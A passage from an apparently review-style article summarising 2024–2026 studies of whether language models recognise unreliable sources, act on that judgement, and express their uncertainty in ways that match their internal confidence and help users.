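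These findings don't establish a trend from 2025 to 2026. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) claimed that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", but its evidence was a different study of a partly different set of assistants. The BBC's comparison is still the closest to like-for-like, and it covers only about six months. The EBU's members were looking for ways to continue their research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. To measure change, they would need to keep some questions secret between rounds, ask each question several times and test the same tier of each product.

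## 2025 and 2026: experiments on how models weigh sources

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test separately whether models can recognise a good source and whether they act on that judgement. The first tests of which documents models rely on, in 2023 and 2024, left open whether models fail at the first step or the second, and so do audits of live products, which don't test the steps separately. The newer experiments ask a model to judge a source and then, in a different request, give it a task in which that judgement should matter. Models often recognise the better source but don't act on that judgement, although this depends a great deal on the model and on what is wrong with the source.

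### Rating news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 (405B) to rate news sites as reliable or unreliable. They selected 7,715 English-language sites, half of them rated reliable by NewsGuard, and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text on their home page. They gave the models the text of each home page but no definition of reliability.

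The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but they also rated 15% to 33% of the reliable sites unreliable. GPT-4o mini rated sites unreliable most often. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds, GPT-4o mini's "reliable" ratings would match NewsGuard's 96% of the time and its "unreliable" ratings only 75%. A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, also has a middle category. The models' ratings matched that service's on more than 90% of the sites at either extreme but varied on the middle category, where GPT-4o mini rated 75% of the sites unreliable and Gemini 48%.

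All three models called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable more often than reliable sites of the centre or left. When asked which words on the page had determined their ratings, GPT-4o mini and Llama often gave "local news" for reliable sites, and all three models often gave "Trump" for unreliable ones. Such cues may work on average but still mislead on a careful site that covers partisan politics. NewsGuard's rating is only one organisation's judgement, and it covers things that a home page may not show, such as whether a site corrects its mistakes. Even so, these models from 2024 could mostly tell a conspiracy site from a newspaper.

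### A budget figure from a short story

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models use this ability. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know the answers from memory. GPT-4o then wrote about each one in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan-fiction site. Every document carried a matching web address. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a worried mother in a short story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

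The test has three tasks. In the first, the model gets only one relevant document, which comes from an untrustworthy source, and should reply "I don't know". In the second, a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one contradict each other. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything that appears only in the untrustworthy source. Every prompt includes irrelevant web pages and an instruction to discard untrustworthy sources.

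The first task proved the hardest, though it looks like the easiest. Every model gave the bad source's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. They did much better when they also had a good source to compare it with, and all of them could say which sources were better when asked directly. This resembles what Kadavath and colleagues found with base models, which could choose well among concrete options but tended not to choose "none of the above". Obedience may explain some of the failures in earlier tests, but it doesn't explain this one, because the instructions explicitly asked the model to ignore such sources.

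Reasoning models did better on all three tasks, and o3-mini beat the presumably much larger GPT-4o. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that a reasoning model can write down its judgement of each source and then use it, though some models copied the bad figure even after warning against its source. The larger Gemma and Llama models were mostly no better than the smaller ones. On the second task, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell behind o3-mini partly because it more often replied "I don't know", which counted as a failure even though it is a much smaller problem for a user than the wrong budget.

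The researchers also made 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one on the same subject from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. Models generally did worse on these pairs, where both articles read like news and writing style was less of a clue to reliability. This suggests that style had helped the models in the main test.

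### Changing only the name of the source

Schuster and colleagues took style out of the comparison. They gave 13 open models two plain tables about the same fictional person, building or organisation, with one detail changed, such as a date of birth. They then attributed one table to, say, a civil registry and the other to a social media user. A model's preference for a source is the change in the probability it gives to that source's answer:

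$$\mathrm{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

If a model gives answer A a 50% probability without sources and 70% when the registry supports A and the social media user supports B, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders so that they wouldn't mistake a tendency to choose the first table for a preference for its source.

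Every model gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. That order is sensible for official facts such as dates of birth. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, though circulation and follower counts are much weaker evidence of accuracy. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

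The researchers then asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared these ratings with the models' behaviour for 15 pairs of source types in all 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model favoured the source it rated as more credible, but less strongly than its rating implied. In 38 cases, it favoured the source it rated as less credible.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two tables most of the time, and naming the sources barely changed how often they abstained. Repeating the less credible source's claim could also reverse the models' source preferences. Schuster and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The 13 models they tested belong to the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma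 3 families, so these results don't cover the commercial reasoning models of 2026.

### One analyst against three other sources

A source's name is only one sign of its quality, so a careful reader also checks whether the evidence makes sense. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models do this, in more than a million trials with Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 (32B) and OLMo 3.1 (32B).

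Each trial is a workplace chat thread. In one of them, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers and the firm's own analyst each give a figure, and someone asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. Two other threads concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county. The analyst's message came in six forms, shown here for a claim of 75%:

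1. The figure alone.
2. The figure with a sound method: 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts.
3. The same method with valid statistics: a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%.
4. The same method with impossible statistics: an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, along with a tiny p-value.
5. An unsuitable method full of technical terms, with a statistic attached.
6. The unsuitable method without the statistic.

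The Source Preference Index measures how far the model followed the analyst:

$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y}-c}{a-c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources. The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches that average and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. For example, if the other sources average 82%, the analyst's figure is 49% and the model's estimate is 54%, the index is $(54-82)/(49-82)$, or about 0.85. The estimate is then about 85% of the way from the average to the analyst's figure.

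When nobody agreed with the analyst, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.45 on average compared with the figure alone. This was reasonable, because an analysis of 2,400 accounts is better evidence than a partner's impression. The unsuitable method hardly changed the estimates, so technical vocabulary alone had little effect. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.02, but some of the disclosures were easy to miss, such as "They came in on the B", which meant that the customer had invested in the company.

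### Statistics that cannot be right

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Its width depends on the size of the sample. With 2,400 accounts and a retention rate of 75%, the distance from the middle of the interval to either end is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017$$

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of about 3.5 points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, or 58 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

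The flaws in the other two threads take more knowledge to spot. The advertising experiment covered 14 regions, and there are 3,432 ways to choose which seven see the campaign. A test that compares the result with every possible choice can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. In the disease thread, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical data, although measurement noise limits the correlation to about 0.75.

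Pradhan and Goley first showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only the reviews that identified the actual flaw. The models identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. Five models identified the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 in 20%. The models identified the p-value flaw in 0% to 23%.

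Averaged across the three threads, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. For example, if valid statistics raised the index by 0.10 above the level for the method alone, impossible ones would raise it by about 0.07. The results differed considerably between threads. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, where an equal share would be 25%.

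| Model | Retention: method only | Retention: valid statistics | Retention: impossible statistics | Disease: method only | Disease: valid statistics | Disease: impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
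| Qwen3 (32B) | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention thread, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit, while the other three models gave it partial credit. Pradhan and Goley write that a rational agent should treat impossible statistics as no more credible than no statistics, and the first three models met that standard. One could apply a stricter standard and doubt the 75% as well, because an analyst who reports an impossible interval has either made a mistake or made something up.

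The disease thread is stronger evidence of a gap between recognising a flaw and acting on it. Five of the models usually spotted the impossible correlation when they saw it alone, yet in the thread the analyst had more influence with it than with the valid correlation of 0.71, presumably because a higher correlation looks like better evidence. The advertising thread is little evidence either way, since models can't be expected to act on a flaw they can't recognise.

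The models' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. In the retention thread, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases, and even then they endorsed the analyst about half to three quarters of the time. In one trial, Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" but still planned an estimate of 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49%. Switching reasoning off in the Claude and Qwen models did not change the overall pattern. Reasoning helped much more in the SMeL Test, perhaps because models can identify fan fiction from its web address but need to do a calculation to see that an interval is impossible.

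### Do warnings help?

Pradhan and Goley tested three warnings in the system prompt. The first asked the model to evaluate all sources critically and had no meaningful effect. The second asked it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as precision too high for the sample size. Writing such a checklist in practice would require knowing the flaws in advance, so its effect is roughly the most that a warning could achieve. The table gives the Source Preference Index for a lone dissenting analyst, with and without the checklist. The last two columns are calculated from the published changes.

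| Model | Impossible, no warning | Valid, no warning | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

After reading the checklist, Opus and Sonnet relied much less on impossible statistics, but they also relied less on valid ones. Qwen and OLMo relied more on both. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce "blanket skepticism" instead of discernment, but their figures are somewhat more encouraging. The gap between reliance on valid statistics and reliance on impossible ones grew in all six models, and GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics fell by nearly half while its reliance on valid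 ones fell very little. The second warning, which was more realistic, worked less well. It was clearly selective only in Opus, where the index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones. In Sonnet, the index fell slightly more for valid statistics than for impossible ones.

### Looking inside the models

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen and OLMo to find out what the models compute as they process the thread. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained each probe on one thread and tested it on another, so a probe could succeed only by relying on something the subjects have in common.

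Probes trained to tell sound methods from unsuitable ones carried over well, with an average AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes trained to tell valid statistics from impossible ones carried over barely better than chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. So both models have a general representation of whether a method sounds right for the job, but the probes detected no equally general representation of whether the statistics are possible.

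When the models saw the analyst's claim alone, the second kind of probe had average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, but those averages count a probe that consistently ranks claims the wrong way round as a success. In Qwen, a probe trained on retention and tested on the disease claims had an AUROC of 0.26, which entered the average as 0.74. The activations therefore contained traces of each flaw but no shared signal for impossible numbers, so the averages don't support Pradhan and Goley's interpretation that the thread suppresses a signal that is otherwise present.

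Training plausibly explains this. Published text contains many examples of good and bad methods, but its statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model learns little from it about spotting impossible ones. Post-training did little to correct this in OLMo, whose developer publishes a version from each stage. The model's index was 0.44 higher for a sound method than for an unsuitable one after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.61 higher after the last round of reinforcement learning. Between the same two stages, the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems trains a model to calculate from the numbers it receives, but does little to train it to question them.

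### Swapping two observers' track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used a source's past record as a sign of reliability that takes no special knowledge to judge. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Later checks confirmed seven of the first observer's eight earlier reports but only four of the second's. A matching version swaps the two records and changes nothing else. In separate requests, the model must name the observer with the better record and choose the location that the evidence better supports.

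The effect of the swap is the change in how often the model chooses the second observer's answer, B:

$$\Delta = P(B \mid \text{second observer has the better record}) - P(B \mid \text{first observer has the better record})$$

A value of 100 points means the model always sided with the better record, and 0 means the swap made no difference overall. The researchers tested 13 models on 500 scenarios. The table shows some of the results for the 300 most tightly controlled ones. The last two columns show, for two designs, how much the models' choices changed when the reports came from separate original observations instead of a shared one.

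| Model | Named the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence, first design | Effect of independence, second design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 99% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 100% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 100% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
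| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |

All seven models almost always recognised the better record, but how much it affected their choices varied widely. Three successive Qwen models practically ignored it. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, the effect of the better record rose from 6.3 points to 100, while the effect of independence in the first design fell from 70.2 points to 0.7.

Despite that fall, GPT-6 Sol still distinguished independent evidence from copies. The first design also varied the sources' track records, and GPT-6 Sol's choices followed those almost completely, leaving little room for other factors to affect them. The second design kept the number of messages and messengers the same and varied only whether the messengers passed on one observation or two. There, independence still moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points.

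These choices have no single right answer, so the table is not a ranking. If only the two observers' reports mattered, the observer with the better track record should be believed. Without other information about the observers, a standard estimate from such short track records is that the better one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the better one. But the scenarios also included a trusted record from earlier in the day, and the observers' evidence only partly identified the object. A careful reader could give these facts more weight and keep the same answer when the observers' track records are swapped.

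A forced choice is also a crude measure of influence. Even a slight preference for the better record will reverse every answer and produce an effect of 100 points if the other evidence is balanced, but the record may influence a model without ever changing its answer if that evidence is strong. Asking for the probability of each location would have shown these smaller effects. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, all the models in the table chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

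Naming the observer with the better record is also easier than getting both scores exactly right. Qwen3.5 (27B) got both scores right in only about 55% of cases, and it never recognised when the two records were equal. Settings may explain some of the difference between companies' models, since Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models without extended reasoning and the commercial ones with their providers' default settings.

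The researchers also tried to make three Qwen models use what they had recognised. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5 (27B) and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6 (27B). Irrelevant text of about the same length did not produce this increase. The effect reached about 65 points in both models when the restated facts were organised into a list and accompanied by a general rule about weighing evidence that mentioned past reliability, quality, independence and timing. In a smaller Qwen model (9B), the effect stayed below one point throughout, although the rule made the model more sensitive to independent evidence.

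The rule worked better than most of the warnings about impossible statistics, probably because it was easier to apply. The prompt already gave the track records as plain counts, so a model only had to use them, whereas it could recognize an impossible interval only by checking it. Neither study shows that a short instruction would work on ordinary web pages, which rarely give a source's record next to its claim.

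### The user as a source

The user is also a source. People are often wrong about facts, so a model shouldn't accept a claim just because the user believes it. But the user is the best available source on their own beliefs, so writing "I believe that…" is good evidence that they hold the belief, even if it is false. A doctor, for example, may need to record a patient's false belief accurately before deciding how to respond to it.

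James Zou and colleagues tested this distinction in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, which Nature Asia summarised in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). They asked 24 models 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. The older models came out before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the newer group starts with GPT-4o.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
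|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging the user's belief when it was false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in acknowledging another person's belief when it was false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The models tended to correct a user's false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it. This is close to the opposite of sycophancy. The correction may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the question, which was about what the user believes.

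The newer models had almost stopped making this mistake with sentences such as "Mary believes that…", so they could evidently separate what someone believes from what is true. They had hardly improved with "I believe that…". Post-training that rewards models for correcting users' errors could produce this difference, but the averages can't confirm this because the two groups contain different models.

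## 2024 to 2026: what users are told and what they report

Most experiments on uncertainty ask a model for a percentage, a score or a choice between fixed options. In ordinary use, the only sign of doubt people get is the wording of the reply, such as "I think it opens at ten, but check the website". Such hedges help only if the model includes them when its answer is unreliable and leaves them out otherwise.

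### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure this:

1. Let the model answer a factual question, such as when Barack Obama was born.
2. Have a second model judge, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true. This is the answer's decisiveness. It is close to 1 for "August 1961" and lower for "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure".
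3. Ask the question 20 more times. The model's confidence is the share of new answers that don't contradict the original one.
4. Compare the two figures:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

If 12 of the 20 new answers agree with the original, the confidence is 0.6. A flat assertion then scores 0.6, and a hedge that readers take to mean "65% likely" scores 0.95. The measure compares the model's wording with the consistency of its answers, not with the truth, so a model that flatly states the same wrong date every time counts as perfectly faithful.

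A simple average would favour models that usually give consistent answers, because they would score well even if they never hedged. Yona and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by confidence and weighted each level equally, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. The table shows the results on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge when unsure | Told to hedge, with examples |
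|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

With the plain prompt, none of the models hedged. That prompt asked for a single short sentence, which may have discouraged hedging, but telling the models to hedge when unsure helped only a little.

Even the 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a model words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$, its score is

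$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

The score is 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain, but 0.75 for one that sounds 50% sure of every answer. The second model would beat every model in the table, although readers couldn't use its hedges to decide which answers to doubt. A model can therefore score better by hedging more, even if its hedges are no more informative. Yona and colleagues also compared decisiveness with confidence directly and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and didn't hedge some that they gave inconsistently.

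The score also leaves out questions that a model declined to answer, so a model got no credit for sensibly declining its most doubtful questions. Models declined 1% of questions with the plain prompt and 10% when told to hedge.

Training can make models' hedging better match their uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added suitable hedges to chat models' own answers and fine-tuned the models on the result. The models learned to hedge in line with how much their answers varied, and the fine-tuning did not change the answers.

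### "Perhaps" and "I think"

A model might use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its repeated answers nearly always agreed, a regular user could learn that "perhaps" signals high confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers.

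The table shows how far a model's confidence in a sentence typically was from the average confidence for the phrase it used, first on new questions from the same set and then on questions from other sets. The last column shows how much the phrases' averages varied, measured as their standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, other sets | Difference between phrases |
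|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In GPT-5, the same phrase often went with different levels of confidence on different sets of questions. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the phrases became more stable in meaning but harder to tell apart. This is not clearly an improvement for readers, because meanings are easy to keep stable when all the phrases mean nearly the same thing.

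For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from one question set to the next. But much of that agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they removed that category, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 (32B). For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it contains.

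### Hesitant reasoning

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe I should check" in their working, which some products show to users. Gani and colleagues tested whether such language reflects real doubt. Their most direct comparison was between two chat models and versions of the same models fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the Llama model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.96 to 0.58. But both models' internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities and activations, rose slightly.

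The hesitation can still be useful. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, considering alternatives improved stated confidence. A phrase such as "but maybe" can prompt a useful check, but it is a weak indicator of how likely the current step is to be wrong. A user who reads the working as a step-by-step record of the model's uncertainty will be misled.

The conclusion depends on the measure of internal confidence. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with an estimate based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with one based on whether the model would write a consistent step if it tried again. Gani and colleagues also scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, and used a modified version of Yona's measure that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. Their scores, mostly between 0.64 and 0.79, therefore can't be compared with Yona's to claim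 progress since 2024.

They also tried prompts from *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of hedging in models without extended reasoning. One prompt told the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty. Such prompts had helped ordinary chat models, but with reasoning models, accuracy improved while the average match between wording and confidence stayed almost unchanged.

### Asking for a score instead

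A user who doesn't trust a model's wording can ask it to rate its confidence as a number. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On multiple-choice tasks, the average correlation between these ratings and the models' token probabilities was 0.135, so one measure accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other.

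The correlation is low partly because post-trained models often gave high ratings and their token probabilities were often close to 1, which left little variation to correlate. It also doesn't show whether the ratings or the token probabilities were wrong, since post-training distorts token probabilities too. But the ratings of post-trained models matched actual accuracy less closely than those of base models, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29 against 0.19.

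Newer versions weren't consistently better. Confidence ratings followed token probabilities more closely in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 3, but less closely in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5. When the prompt began with criticism, praise or irrelevant text, the ratings were higher and followed token probabilities less closely. A user who scolds a chatbot for being wrong may therefore get a more confident reply without better grounds for that confidence.

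Weak ratings can still be useful when many are combined. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73% of the time, and a vote weighted by the model's ratings was right 78%. The weighted vote used a different prompt, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain.

### What people think the model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. The 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's internal confidence.

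The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, UC Irvine (2025) quoted Steyvers on the "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

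The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The same trust would be less misplaced in everyday use, where questions are easier. The poor separation of right from wrong answers is more worrying, because higher accuracy wouldn't fix it.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants trusted "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the reply contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

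The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people didn't answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. Unlike most users, they had no search engine.

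Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why a model with useful internal confidence would write explanations that hide it. Preference training may reward long, convincing explanations, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters disliked hedging. The model may also, once it has written an answer, continue with text that supports it.

Forcing a model to hedge can add a false statement to a correct answer. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, it justified the doubt with a false claim that two carts that had stuck together might be moving in different directions.

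People also infer more from particular phrases than models' use of them supports. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players relied on the assistant 52% of the time when it wrote "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". With only 25 players, small differences mean little, but the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" amounts to ten players. Few models in Liu and Cohan's study use their phrases consistently enough to justify such a difference.

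### Random hedges that still helped

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's hedging affects what people do. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real Copilot replies. Half the replies were wrong. For one group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

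| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

The first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately, mainly because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. These hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which supports the commercial worry about candid assistants. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, neither of them statistically significant. Even the group that saw first-person hedges did no better than people without AI, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

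The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own web search when the reply was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not. This is the best evidence in favour of hedging more, but it depends on how often the assistant was wrong. If 95% of its replies had been right, most of the extra searching would have confirmed correct answers.

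### Informative and blanket hedging

Hedges are more useful when an assistant hedges its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. For example, an assistant might be right 70% of the time and hedge 90% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it would hedge 27 wrong ones and 14 right ones. Its hedged answers would be right 34% of the time and its unhedged answers 95% of the time. A user who checked only the 41 hedged answers would miss three errors.

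If the same assistant adds "I may be wrong, so please verify this" to every answer, each answer is still 70% likely to be right, so the user has to check all 100 or accept 30 errors. New users do learn from the caveat that the assistant is fallible, but a single notice would be enough for that.

Critics of blanket caveats also argue that these caveats teach people to ignore warnings, including important ones. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In Zhou and colleagues' longer game, confident errors did more lasting harm to players' judgement than needless doubt did. However, the game was only a few rounds of trivia, so it can't show how people respond to reading the same caveat every day for a year.

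A hedge can also be specific about what is in doubt. In the museum example, a traveller who reads "the museum's own site says it is closed on Mondays, but an undated listing says it is open" knows which claim to check and where. "Opening hours may vary" is also true, but it applies to any museum and doesn't identify the conflict between the two sources.

### What users' own accounts can add

Users see behavior that benchmarks often miss, because benchmarks tend to ask for short answers or fixed formats, and some exclude hedged replies. Only free-form use shows whether an assistant volunteers that its source is weak, or adds so many caveats that a sound answer is hard to find. In Kim and colleagues' study, one participant complained that the system with first-person hedges was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". Thirteen participants wrote that its uncertainty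 had prompted them to do their own search.

None of these studies followed the same users from one generation of models to the next, so they can't show whether people found later assistants more candid. Informal comparisons could help fill the gap, but they are easy to misread. People notice a confident fabrication only if they check it or already know the answer, while anyone can see a needless caveat, so complaints will overstate excessive hedging relative to fabrication. People are also more likely to post about a striking failure than about ordinary answers.

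People also change what they ask. Suppose someone asks an older assistant 90 easy questions, of which it gets 5% wrong, and ten hard ones, of which it gets half wrong. They see about ten errors. A newer assistant has half the error rate on each kind of question, so they ask it 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. They now see about 14 errors and could honestly report that the new model is worse.

In an undated Hacker News thread about Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other recent models, commenters mostly debated published hallucination rates instead of describing how their own assistants had changed. One of them, aesthesia, pointed out that these rates don't measure how often users will encounter fabrications, because that also depends on how often the model lacks the answer. Another, in-silico, suggested that a stronger model's remaining errors may be on the questions where mistakes are hardest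 to detect.

A third commenter, sgc, argued that the models' ranking would change if the prompt told them that admitting missing information was useful. Two people who use the same model with different standing instructions may also see quite different amounts of hedging, and a developer can change the model or its instructions without telling them. A report that a newer assistant admits doubt more readily is therefore much more useful if it gives the exact model, the date and the instructions, and includes the older assistant's answers to the same questions.

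## Late 2025 to late 2026: successive models on the same tests

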